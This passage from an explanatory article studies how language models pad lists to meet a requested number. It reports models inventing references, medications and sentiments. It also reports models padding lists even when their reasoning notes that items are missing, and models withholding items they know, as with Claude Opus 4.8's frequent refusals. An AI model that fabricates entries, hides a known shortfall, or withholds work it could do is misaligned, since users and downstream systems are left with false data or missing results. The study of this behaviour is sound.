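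The results also bear on whether models fabricate because training rewards them for meeting requests. Naboulsi predicted that, if so, fabrication would rise most on questions about obscure works. Fabrication rose steeply with training, but not especially on those questions. Most of the increase appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", and plain instruction-following could also explain the results.

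Topaz and colleagues asked for only one reference at a time. They removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and had 26 models try to supply it without web search. The models fabricated 55% of their 24,518 responses. The five models released in 2026, the most recent in any of these studies, fabricated 35% of theirs.

The task was harder because 50 of the removed references were fabrications in published papers. For those, the models had no original to recall, although another real paper might have supported the text. Even a request for one reference can exceed what a model knows, and most models then give one anyway.

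### Models that hold back

Of the 26 models in that test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 15%, both explaining that they couldn't supply reliable details. The others declined less than 3% of the time.

Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10%, but that rate counts every refusal as an answer without a fabrication. Among the references it gave, 21% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated only 13% and hardly ever declined.

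Caution probably also reduced the number of correct answers from Opus 4.8. Its refusals and fabrications mean that at most 38% of its responses named a real paper, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 78%. Unless the newer model could recall far fewer papers, it must have withheld many references that it could have given. The test requested one reference at a time, which allows only an answer or a refusal, so it can't show whether Opus 4.8 would give six papers and stop when asked for ten.

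Naser comes closer to that situation. The instructions to ten small and mid-range models included "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers." A model that is confident of only six can't follow both instructions. GPT-5-mini gave about 3,600 references and GPT-5-nano about 3,300, while the other eight models each gave between 6,800 and 9,000. The two GPT-5 models also had the lowest fabrication rates, at 11% and 23%, compared with 29% to 57% for the rest. Naser suggests that these two models may cite only when confident.

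That may be right, but these totals also include a second task, in which models chose five papers from a supplied list. A model that recalled very little and picked correctly from the list would also produce few references and few fabrications.

The ranking also depends on the checker's cut-off. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80 out of 100, but a second check of a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 found that 71 were genuine. With the cut-off at 65, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate falls from 57% to 23%, and GPT-5-nano drops from second place to fifth. GPT-5-mini stays first, at 9%, so the evidence for shorter, more accurate lists comes mainly from one model.

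Naser also reports that no model gave formal references when the prompt didn't request them, and concludes that the request causes the fabrication. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything. The 3,030 answers without references show that the models can follow that instruction, but not what they do when a prompt doesn't mention references.

### Web search and reasoning

A model with a search tool doesn't depend on its memory for papers, but it can still find too few if not enough exist or the search misses them. It can also copy details incorrectly. Topaz and colleagues recommend taking the full record from a database instead of letting the model complete it, which would prevent the made-up co-authors they found.

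The one large comparison found no average benefit from web search and step-by-step reasoning, though the result is hard to interpret. Xu, Qiu and colleagues ran their requests with both features on and again with both off. On average, 55% of references were invalid with the features on and 53% with them off. The difference was less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models. With the features on, Baidu's ERNIE improved by 8 points, while GPT-5 got worse by 16 and ByteDance's UI-TARS by 19.

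A model that looked up each paper should improve by much more than a point. The researchers controlled reasoning and search through another company's service, and most likely the setting didn't lead to a proper search for many models. They also always switched the two on together, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of search.

Asking models to check references worked badly under the same conditions. The 13 models judged 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than chance. The best, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Looking up each title in a database is safer. Repeating the original request also gives some indication of which references are real, because real papers tend to recur, unlike most invented ones.

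### Fabricated references in print

Some fabricated references reach published papers. In 2026, Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers had flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary surgery. Xu, Qiu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 references, and after a month of checking by hand they classed 739 as invalid, including 603 that they couldn't trace. An average of 0.9% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.6% in 2025. The earlier average includes papers from before ChatGPT existed, so language models can't be responsible for all the invalid references.

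## Deciding what a correct short answer is

When a student asks for ten papers and the model knows six, it can list those six or invent four more to reach ten. Researchers have to decide whether accuracy or the requested number matters more before they can count errors, and developers have to decide this before they can train a model to do better.

### The case for truth

Barali and Paudel faced this choice in their study of emails and other documents. Their prompts said "List all the requests" above a schema that demanded, for example, at least three, and many of the documents held fewer. Before the main experiment they ruled that a correct output obeys the instruction and not the minimum. They gave three reasons:

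- The instruction concerns one particular document, whereas a developer writes a schema once, before seeing any documents.
- A short list is correct data, and a note or placeholder tells the reader that items are missing. A padded list passes every format check and is wrong.
- If the minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, including invented entries.

The second reason applies well beyond documents. A program that needs ten entries and gets six stops with an error that somebody notices, but it keeps running if it gets six real papers and four invented ones. The first reason is narrower. It doesn't apply to a student who types "ten papers", because the student chose the number for that request.

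### The case for the number

The student may have a good reason for wanting ten, such as the rules of an assignment. The number requested can also be evidence of how many items exist. If a lawyer who has read a contract asks for its five deadlines and the model finds four, the model has probably missed one and should read the contract again. A house rule of five takeaways per newsletter is not evidence that a particular issue has five.

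Software may fail on a short list, which can be a serious problem if it happens thousands of times a night. But the developer can usually fix that by changing the format, whereas nobody who receives a list with false entries can easily repair it.

Weak candidates may be worth including if a person reviews every entry and missing an item would be serious, as with the medications in a patient's file. When the decoder enforced a minimum number of items, the models that Barali and Paudel tested found 91% of the true items across all documents, compared with 83% when the prompt gave no number. They found more because they listed more, but many of the other entries were padding.

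Finally, merely showing the models a minimum did not make them find more of the true items, though a number might have kept a model from stopping its search too early. On documents with fewer items than the minimum, the models left out about 18% of the true items, compared with 17% when they were shown no number. The extra entries were therefore not items that they would otherwise have missed.

### How the arguments apply to the four cases

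If someone asks for 25 colours of the Olympic rings, a model has no reason to try to reach that number. The rings have only five colours, so the request is a mistake and no guess at a sixth could be right. At most, the model can offer something related, labelled as what it is. For example, someone who asks for ten planets might be glad to have Pluto and Ceres listed separately as dwarf planets.

When the items come from a document, the model should also list only those the document contains, but the number requested can be a reason to check again, as with the lawyer's deadlines. A second reading takes little effort because the whole source is available. If the model finds nothing new, it should leave the list short.

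For ideas, by contrast, giving the full number is usually right. If someone asks for ten names for a time zone, a dull tenth name misleads nobody and is easy to ignore. The exception is a request that also sets a standard the later ideas would fail, such as names that no company has registered.

The moth papers are the hardest case. More papers exist, so a half-remembered title could lead the student to a real one. The model therefore has some reason to offer more than six entries, but not to present guesses as being as reliable as the rest.

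### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version includes a rule for instructions beyond a model's capabilities (OpenAI, 2025). The model should say explicitly that it can't fulfil the instruction and then try to follow the others, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. For the student's request, that means listing six papers and telling the student that the list is short. Listing six without mentioning the shortfall would not be explicit, and refusing would be wrong because the model can still list papers on the subject.

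OpenAI has since replaced that version with one announced on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version organises its guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found no fundamental change to the chain of command, which determines which instructions take priority. The rule about impossible instructions was in that part, so it has probably survived in some form.

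Mowshowitz also quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally or aiming for immediate approval, and against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A list padded to ten looks like the first error, since it has the right length and pleases at a glance. A model makes the second error if it silently decides that six papers are enough. A notice avoids both by leaving the decision to the student.

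According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The update also clarified how models should handle false premises, which would cover a request for 25 Olympic colours.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, so it shouldn't list ten papers without marking the ones it is unsure of. It also shouldn't pass off a watered-down result as its best work, which would count against giving six papers when it could have given nine.

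A model can always write ten titles, so whether it "can't fulfil" the request depends on how sure it must be that each paper exists. The October 2025 rule sets no threshold for this, and it doesn't settle whether the model may add guesses after admitting the shortfall.

Instructions can also conflict with the notice. Mowshowitz reported in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that in an older version of the Spec, the rule against lying was a default, which users could explicitly override. The advice to express uncertainty was only a guideline, which context alone could override. Under those rules, a prompt that prohibits commentary, as some in the reference studies do, could suppress a notice, but it would hardly give the model permission to invent papers.

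A smaller difficulty arises when the number of items is set by a developer's hidden instructions. In the October 2025 version, the duty to be explicit came with a caveat about privileged information, which can include such instructions. A model that must write five takeaways but finds only three can write "This article has three main points" without mentioning the rule.

Published rules are also only aims. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

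### Three notices that are easy to confuse

A shortfall notice can itself be false. The table compares three that sound alike.

| Notice | What it describes | When it is true | What the student will probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only six exist" | Everything published on the subject | Nobody has written a seventh paper | Stop looking |
| "I know only six" | What the model can recall | The model can't produce a seventh correctly | Look elsewhere |
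| "I found six in this search" | One search | The search took place and found six suitable papers | Try other search terms or databases |

In the moth example, "only six exist" is false, because there are at least ten. The student could check all six papers, find that they are real, and still not discover the error. The claim might end up in a thesis as evidence that researchers have neglected the subject. A model writing from memory can rarely know that its list of published research is complete. It can safely say a list is complete for small, closed sets like the colours of the Olympic rings, and usually for items in a short email. For an 80-page contract, "I found four deadlines" is better than "there are four deadlines".

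"I know only six" is more modest but still hard to verify, because what a model can recall depends on how you ask. "I can recall six that I'm confident about" claims less and is more likely to be true.

"I found six in this search" is the easiest answer to check, especially if it includes the name of the database and the search terms. But the student's model has no search tool, so its answer would describe a search that never happened.

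Not every short list needs a notice. Barali and Paudel accept a list without one if it contains the document's true items and then stops. That makes sense when the instruction is to list all the requests, because stopping implies there are no more. But when the request was for ten papers, stopping at six could mean any of the three things in the table, or that the answer was cut off.

Models sometimes don't tell the user about a shortfall even when it appears in their reasoning. Barali and Paudel let Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, reason before answering. In 88% to 89% of the cases where the model then padded its list, a phrase search found a mention of the shortfall in its reasoning.

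### Four replies to the student

The model could answer the request for ten papers in at least four ways:

- It lists six papers and adds: "These are the only ones I can recall with confidence. There are probably others."
- It lists the six and then four more under a separate heading: "Unverified leads. I only half remember these, so details may be wrong and some may not exist."
- It lists the six and adds: "I can't recall any more with confidence. Should I include studies of other artificial light, such as greenhouse lamps? If you turn on web search, I can also look for more."
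- It writes "Here are ten papers on how street lighting affects moths" and lists the six and four guesses in the same style.

With the earlier confidence figures, 95% for each of the six papers and 10% for each of the four guesses, a list of ten contains the same number of correct entries on average whether or not the guesses are marked as leads. But a student with an unmarked list has to check all ten entries to find the false ones, and one who checks nothing ends up with about four false references. If the list is marked, the student can ignore the leads and lose only 0.4 of a correct paper on average.

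How useful the leads are depends on how likely they are to be right. If each has a 10% chance of being a suitable paper, the student would look up four titles for about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one. Searching a database for "moths" and "street lights" would be a better use of the time. If the model did half remember the papers and each had a 50% chance, the same four lookups would turn up two suitable papers on average.

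The offer to widen the subject changes what counts as a correct entry. A study of moths and greenhouse lamps is padding if the model adds it to a list about street lighting without saying so, but it belongs there once the student agrees to include other kinds of light. The offer needs a reply, so it is no use in an automated process. The model should also offer only what it can do. If it has no search tool, a promise to search the web would be another false statement.

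For a student in a chat, the six papers with a notice and a short offer seem best. Leaving out the offer is nearly as good, and safer when nobody will reply. A grader would have to score these differences, and the scores would depend on how heavily it penalises errors and omissions.

### When marked guesses are acceptable

Marked guesses are acceptable when the reader will check them before relying on them and a wrong one wastes little more than the time it takes to look up. A librarian trying to trace a half-remembered paper may want every lead. Someone who needs a finished bibliography, or a list of drugs that are safe to take together, is better off with a shorter list without guesses.

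The mark also has to be accurate. "Unverified" suggests that the model has some reason to think the paper exists, so the label is wrong if the model combined a plausible title with a common surname to reach ten. A model that can't tell a vague memory from an invention should leave both out. Otherwise it will still invent papers to fill the list and label them as leads.

The answer should mark each guess or put the guesses in a separate section. A general warning that "some of these may be inaccurate" doesn't show which four items are guesses, and it would fit almost any answer, so readers learn to skip it.

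A warning that titles are unverified is easy to lose when the text is copied. A student who copies the ten titles into an essay may leave the heading behind. A program that stores only the title, authors and year of each paper will discard a warning written outside those fields. Writing "(unverified)" in the title field keeps the warning but changes the title, so a later database search may fail even if the paper is real. The warning is kept intact only if it has its own field and the next program reads that field.

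The model often can't tell what will happen to its answer. The October 2025 OpenAI Spec notes that a model called by a developer's application doesn't know whether there is a separate end user, or how its output relates to what that person sees. If a request comes through such an application and the format has no place to mark guesses, the model should leave them out.

### Short lists from models that know more

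A model can also stop too soon. Barali and Paudel found this when they added a line to the prompt telling models to list all available items if there were fewer than the minimum. The line removed, on average, the padding that the minimum had caused, but the models left out 24% of the true items, compared with 17% when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave a maximum instead of a minimum, they left out 21%, even though these documents held fewer items than the maximum.

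When a model leaves out items it knows, the omission is harder to notice than a missing statement that the list is short. If a model could have named nine papers correctly but gives six and adds "I know only six", a student can't tell its answer from an honest one by a model that really knows six. The student misses three papers and has no reason to suspect it. Claude Opus 4.8 probably withheld many references that it could have given correctly.

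The simplest check is to ask for more. If the student writes "Are there any others?" and the model adds three real papers, the first answer stopped too soon. But the question also pressures a model that had stopped in the right place to add more, so the student has to look up any additions. When the items come from a document, asking the model to reread a particular part is better than asking for more items, because it tells the model where to look without implying that there is anything to find.

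## Writing requests and output formats that allow a short list

The student can get an honest list of six papers only if the request allows a list that short. In a chat, a few extra words can allow it, though models don't always follow them. In software, the output format can rule out a short list before the model sees the document.

### A minimum in a schema

A developer who wants at least three requests from every email might write this JSON schema:

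```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "requests": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 3
    }
  },
  "required": ["requests"]
}
```

The list is an array of strings. Keywords like `minItems` are requirements in JSON Schema (2022), so if `minItems` is greater than two, a list of two fails validation even if the email contains only two requests.

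If the schema is only text in the prompt, one of the two options in Google's *Structured output*, the minimum is an instruction like any other, and the model can still end the list after one request.

A decoder that enforces the minimum removes, at each step, the tokens that would break the schema and picks from the rest. After the model lists the only request in an email, the most likely token might be the bracket that closes the list. With an enforced minimum of three, the decoder removes that bracket, so the model has to begin a second entry and then a third, and the decoder can't check whether those entries are requests.

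The same line of schema can have different effects on different services. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists `minItems` as a supported keyword, except for fine-tuned models. Google Cloud's *Structured output* also lists it, and adds that the service ignores any field it doesn't support. Databricks does not enforce size limits on arrays, according to its *Structured outputs*.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a helper program that removes unsupported limits from the schema, writes them into the field's description and can check the reply afterwards. A note in the code of *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a third-party package, cites Anthropic's rules of November 2025 as supporting only minimum list lengths of 0 and 1. If that is still true, the helper would move a minimum of three items into the description, where the model can read it but isn't forced to meet it. Developers need to find out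 whether their own service enforces a minimum or only shows it to the model, because the difference is large.

### The same documents with and without a minimum

In October 2026, Barali and Paudel published the most thorough test of how asking for a minimum number of items affects the response. They used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job ads, clinical case reports and passages from novels. Each contained zero to six items of the kind they asked for, such as requests in an email or medications in a case report. The lists of true items came from public datasets, which the researchers cleaned up under written rules. To check the lists, each researcher counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One researcher's count matched the list's on 35 documents and the other's on 38.

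The main test covered eight open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Ministral 3 14B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and four sizes of Qwen3.5. Each model received every document in several forms, with no number and with *k* set to 1, 3 and 5. The researchers registered their main comparisons before the full run so that they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards.

The schema for the email about legal costs included a minimum of three items but didn't enforce it, so Qwen3.5-9B could have stopped after the one request instead of adding an ordinary sentence and the sign-off.

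The table gives the averages for the eight models with *k* set to 3 and 5. The first column of figures covers documents with fewer than *k* items, and the other two also include documents with *k* or more.

| What the model was given | Lists that over-count | True items left out | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% | 0.53 |
| Minimum, shown | 55.4% | 18.2% | 0.49 |
| Minimum, enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% | 0.50 |
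| Shown minimum and a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% | 0.56 |
| Enforced minimum with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% | 0.59 |
| "Up to *k*" in words | 42.7% | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| "Exactly *k*" in words | 50.9% | 21.6% | 0.58 |
| Maximum, shown | 35.7% | 20.9% | 0.56 |

Even when the prompt set no minimum, about a third of the lists were too long because of ordinary extraction errors, such as mistaking a remark for a request. The 55.4% includes these errors, so it overstates the effect of the minimum. The minimum accounts for the difference of about 21 percentage points, or one more padded list in every five.

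A later analysis removed most of these ordinary errors by keeping only cases in which a model's list had exactly the right length when the schema showed no number. Showing a minimum in the schema then made 35.2% of the lists too long, while showing a maximum, which changes the prompt just as much, made only 5.0% too long.

The five registered comparisons measured the length of the lists, leaving out exact repeats and placeholders:

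- A shown minimum added 0.62 entries on average, compared with no number.
- Raising the shown minimum from 3 to 5 added 0.61 entries.
- Lists were 1.11 entries longer with a shown minimum than with a shown maximum, partly because the maximum shortened them.
- "Exactly *k*" produced 0.10 more entries than "up to *k*".
- Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum removed 0.54 surplus entries for each place that the document could not fill.

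All five differences were far larger than chance would explain. The second difference shows that models do not fill every empty place, since they added well under one entry on average when given two more places.

Requiring a minimum number of items did not lengthen lists when the document already had enough. The effect therefore comes from slots that no true item can fill, not from a general tendency of schemas to make models write more.

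The effect varied a lot between models. Showing a minimum raised Gemma's share of over-long lists from 14% to 63%, and Olmo's from 42% to 58%. The two smallest Qwen models showed no clear increase in length, but the smallest often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, and the scoring program counted those replies as empty lists. Without that model, the average rises from 35.0% to 59.8%.

Minimums of 3 and 5 are rare in public schemas, where a list minimum is almost always 1. The researchers tested a minimum of 1 on 105 documents with no true items. With no minimum, 34.9% of the replies contained at least one entry. Showing the model the minimum raised that to 42.3%, and enforcing it raised it to 82.4%. A developer may add `minItems: 1` just to catch empty replies, but an empty reply is correct when a document has nothing to list.

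### What fills the extra places

When a minimum number of items was shown, about 63% of the extra entries were grounded padding, meaning text that appears in the source but doesn't belong in the list. For example, one receipt recorded a single purchase, a cream cheese, and Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" to the list of items bought. When the minimum was enforced, 80% of the extra entries were grounded.

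Most of the other entries were invented. A matching program estimated the share of invented entries at 29.5% when the model was shown a minimum, but the program was least reliable on this label. Correcting the estimate with the researchers' own labels lowers it to 23.4%. In one case, a clinical report mentioned three medications. Asked for at least five, Ministral listed the three and added a contrast agent and a sedative, each marked "if applicable". A database of patients' medications could easily store both as fact.

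Checking that each entry occurs in the source document removed almost all the invented entries. However, when the model was shown a minimum number of entries, 46.6% of all the extra entries passed, so passing is weak evidence that an entry belongs on the list. The check also rejected about a fifth of the correct entries, because models sometimes reword what they extract. It is poorly suited to meeting summaries, whose correct entries are new sentences rather than copies.

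### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to leave the minimum in the schema and tell the model it may give fewer. Barali and Paudel tested a line taken from a real extraction prompt: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." On average, models given this line over-counted slightly less than when the prompt gave no number, but they missed more of the true items.

That average combines very different results:

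| Model | Over-count: no number | Over-count: minimum shown | Over-count: line added | Left out: no number | Left out: line added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 63% | 16% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23% | 61% | 42% | 5% | 7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42% | 58% | 19% | 12% | 35% |

The line worked almost perfectly for Gemma, with no drawbacks. With the line, Qwen3.5-27B still wrote nearly twice as many over-long lists as it did when the request gave no number, while Olmo cut its lists so short that it missed a third of the true items. Four of the larger hosted models, including Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models, also kept writing longer lists than they did without a number. A developer can't tell from the average how a given model will respond.

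Writing "up to *k*" in the instruction raised over-counting from 34.5% to 42.7%. Long lists became shorter and some short ones became longer, bringing both closer to *k*. "Up to" still had the best F1, because without a number some lists had many extra entries. Adding "up to *k*" reduced the average number of extra entries from 2.4 to 1.6. Over-counting was similar across all five wordings, ranging from 40.0% for "Do not include more than *k*" to 45.9% for "Return maximum *k*". All five also replaced the words "List all", which may explain part of the change.

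"Up to" suits a developer who worries more about very long lists than about one false entry. It is less suitable when most documents contain one or two items and even one false entry does damage.

A maximum in the schema hardly changed over-counting and made models miss more true items, so it is better to leave the maximum out unless the program can't handle more items.

If the decoder has to enforce a minimum, the model needs a truthful way to fill the empty places. When the schema and the instruction allowed "N/A", over-counting fell from 90.1% to 51.0%. On documents with no true items and a minimum of 1, replies with a false entry fell from 82.4% to 30.0%. The smallest Qwen model still padded 90% of its lists. Ministral padded only 24%, but it missed 29% of the true items, compared with 10% when the minimum was enforced without the "N/A" option. The program that reads the list also has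 to remove the "N/A" entries, or it may report three requests where there was one.

If a person will review every entry, a plain enforced minimum may still be worthwhile, but nine lists in ten will need something deleted.

### Sending a short list back

Many programs check a reply against the schema and, if it fails, return it to the model with the error message. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested such a loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, allowing up to three retries at each of three steps. Of 973 runs, 948 passed all three steps. None of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts passed, but 451 of them led to a valid reply after retries.

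Most of those errors concerned form, such as formatting marks around the JSON or a text field over its length limit. A model can correct these without adding anything false. But when an email contains one request and validation fails because the list needs three, the model can fix the error only by inventing two more. Verma measured only whether replies passed validation, not whether their content was correct, so a padded list would have counted as a success.

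Barali and Paudel took every readable list that was shorter than the minimum the model was shown and sent it back once with the validation error. On documents with too few items, over-counting rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 14.0% to 78.3% for Kimi K3, and from about 22% to about 82% for Ministral. Gemma had the lowest rate after the retry, at 44.0%, and in another 30% of its replies it used a placeholder or a note to say that the list was short.

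These lists were short because the model hadn't padded them to reach the minimum on its first try, and most had no surplus entries. After one retry, Qwen3.5-9B had padded about 380 of 639 such lists. This would look like an improvement in the log because more replies passed validation.

The error message repeats the minimum, so it isn't surprising that models comply. Nobody has tested a retry message that also allows a shorter list. For now, a program should accept a valid short list and retry only for errors that the model can correct without making up items.

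### Noticing the shortfall does not prevent padding

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma over-counted more often under a shown minimum when they could reason before answering, even though reasoning gave them a chance to count the items first. Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose from 43–47% to 81–83%, depending on the run, and Gemma's rose from 61.8% to 66.1%. Kimi K3's rate also rose, but that comparison used only 60 documents and changed another setting as well.

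When Qwen3.5-9B padded a list, its reasoning usually mentioned that it was short of items. A phrase search found such a mention for 59% of Gemma's padded lists and 30% of Kimi K3's. The search can misclassify a sentence, but failure to notice the shortfall is unlikely to explain most of Qwen's padding.

The output format could include a field beside the list, such as `shortfall_note`, where the model can note a shortfall. The schema in these tests had no such field, so it is unknown whether adding one would reduce padding.

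### Forms with no room for "no evidence"

A model can shorten a list, but a form that asks for one value in each field gives it less room to leave something out. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what happens when there is no true value to enter. In one set of 40 inputs, each social media post came with its like and reply counts but not the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the post.

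Usman asked the same question in three ways. In the first, the model answered in prose. The second required a JSON form in which every field also accepted an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" for choices from a fixed set or null (JSON's empty value) for text and lists. The third required a form with no escape values, so the model had to choose a sentiment, fill a list to a minimum length and give a representative quotation.

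| Model | Fabricated in prose | Fabricated with an escape value | Fabricated without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It made up a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the forms with an escape value, and in every form without one. It had the same amount of information about the replies in all three conditions, so the format must have caused the difference.

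For most other models, the format mattered less than Usman's conclusions suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and most of the open models already fabricated in nearly every prose answer, so using a form could not raise the rate much.

The low figures for the other two Claude models in the last column are mostly due to refusals. In all 40 attempts, Haiku 4.5 wrote an explanation in prose instead of filling in the form, and Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON treats such a reply as a failure, which is inconvenient but will be noticed, whereas an invented public mood will not.

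The second set of inputs consisted of 20 customer support tickets without a transcript of the call. The form asked for the customer's sentiment, a list of main complaints and a quotation. GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment on all 20 tickets and complaints on three. It never invented a quotation, and instead wrote that none was available. The 100% fabrication rate for this form is the share of tickets with at least one invented value.

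Usman concludes that a model can't hedge in either fixed choices or lists with a minimum. The results fit this conclusion for fixed choices, but the figure of three in 20 doesn't fit it for lists. A model can write "no complaints available" in a list of text entries, just as it can in a quotation field. Fixed choices such as positive, mixed and negative need an escape value most, because they leave no room for such an answer.

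None of the three Claude models made anything up on the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, and Opus returned a JSON object of its own with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models were not refusing out of general caution. A developer could add a status field like Opus's to the form so a program could read the refusal.

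The open models rarely used escape values, even when an enforced schema allowed them. In 200 trials, five models never used one for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, but used one 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman takes this as a sign that models detect the option but avoid it where using it would mean giving up an answer. Twelve cases, all from two models, are weak evidence for that conclusion.

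Most cells in the table rest on only 40 trials, so a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 91%. Another test used only ten trials per model. It found that telling models not to infer sentiment didn't help four of the six when the form required a sentiment. More importantly for lists, the inputs contained nothing true to report, so PhantomFill can't show whether GPT-5.5, given an email with one request, would list only that request.

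OpenAI's guide warns that a model can hallucinate values to fit a schema when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model to return empty values instead. OpenAI's service requires every field to be present, but a developer can let a field be null as well as text. For a list, the empty value is an empty array, which an enforced `minItems: 1` prohibits.

### Stating how many errors a text contains

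The evidence that a number in the request also affects closed models comes from a proofreading test called ErrorBench. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. Some prompts gave no number, while others said the passage contained exactly N errors, where N was the true number, two more or two fewer.

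The highest and lowest numbers in the prompts differed by four. Between those two prompts, the number of errors that GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported rose by 3.28 to 3.74, or 82% to 94% of that difference. The counts from the two Gemini models changed by only 0.21 and 0.14. Both Gemini models reported two to three errors too few whichever number the prompt gave, so their smaller change doesn't show greater accuracy. They may have ignored the number, or they may have been biased against reporting more errors.

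One passage contained four errors. When GPT-4o wasn't told how many there were, it found only one, "theirselves" for "themselves". When told there were six, it reported that error and five more, but still missed the other three real errors. Four of the five false reports concerned spaces before punctuation marks, and the fifth concerned an article.

Yang describes those spaces as nonexistent, but they may have been in the text GPT-4o received. Standard versions of this dataset separate punctuation from words, and Claude Haiku also reported spacing problems in a different passage. If the models received the text in that form, GPT-4o padded its list with trivial features of the data, much as Qwen added the sign-off from the email. Its list of grammatical errors would still be wrong.

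A number that is too low can make a model leave out real items along with weak ones. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku reported 11 errors when the prompt gave no number and two when it said there were two. Both were plausible corrections, but the list still missed at least two real errors.

Yang's main point is about scoring. One score, Count-F1, compares only the number of reported errors with the true number, *N*. If the model reports *r* errors, the smaller of *r* and *N* is counted as correct. Suppose a passage has five errors and the model reports 12. Precision is 5/12, recall is 5/5 and Count-F1 is 0.59. If the prompt mentions five errors and the model reports five, Count-F1 is a perfect 1, even if all five are false.

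Count-F1 checks the number of errors a model reports, so a prompt that gives the true number supplies the answer. With such a prompt, GPT-5.4's Count-F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right errors stayed at 0.20. In a second test on 83 passages, the models also wrote corrected versions, and a program compared their edits with those of two human annotators. Giving the true number raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average, but the score for the edits by only 0.04.

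The same thing can happen to anyone who judges a list by its length. If a request asks for five action items and every reply has five, this shows only that the model can produce the number of items requested.

ErrorBench shows that closed GPT and Claude models can match a false number in the prompt even when given the whole text. It doesn't directly test requests for a minimum, because its prompts state a supposed fact about the passage, which a model might reasonably trust, while "list at least three" is an instruction. The results also don't show whether the models believed the number, copied it or obeyed it.

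### A procedure for prompt and schema authors

1. Leave `minItems` out when the document determines how many items there are. This includes a minimum of 1, unless every document is certain to contain an item. A shown minimum raised over-counting from 34.5% to 55.4% and an enforced one to 90.1%, but only on open-weight models. Nobody has run this comparison on closed ones.

2. Ask for "all the requests in this email" if missing one would be costly, or for "up to five" if very long lists are the bigger problem. "Up to" had the best F1 on open models. It is untested on closed models, although ErrorBench shows that a number in the prompt can move GPT and Claude.

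3. If a number has to stay, say that a shorter list is fine, and then check what the model leaves out. The line worked well for Gemma, only partly for Qwen3.5-27B and at a high cost for Olmo. It is untested on closed models. The student could write: "List up to ten papers that you are confident exist. If you know fewer, list those and tell me." The evidence from documents may not carry over to memory, and a similar instruction did little for the older models in the trivia test.

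4. Give every required field a truthful way out, especially a field with fixed choices. This step has support from closed models: GPT-5.5 stopped fabricating when the form had an escape value, and Claude Opus 4.8 used it about nine times in ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did not. An "N/A" option under an enforced minimum for a list has been tested only on open models, and half of their lists were still padded.

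5. Don't return a short list with only the validation error. That raised over-counting from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and increased it in every other model tested. Closed models do change their replies to satisfy validators, as Verma found, but nobody has checked whether they pad lists to do so.

6. Before using the format, try it on a few dozen documents whose items somebody has counted, including some with none. Compare the entries themselves with the true items, since ErrorBench shows how misleading a matching number can be. Run the test again after changing the model or the service, because either change can alter how it treats a minimum.

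## Separating items the model knows from guesses

A request that allows a short list only helps if something separates the six papers the model knows from the four it would guess. A program can do this in four steps:

1. Collect candidate papers, from one request or several.
2. Estimate the item confidence of each candidate.
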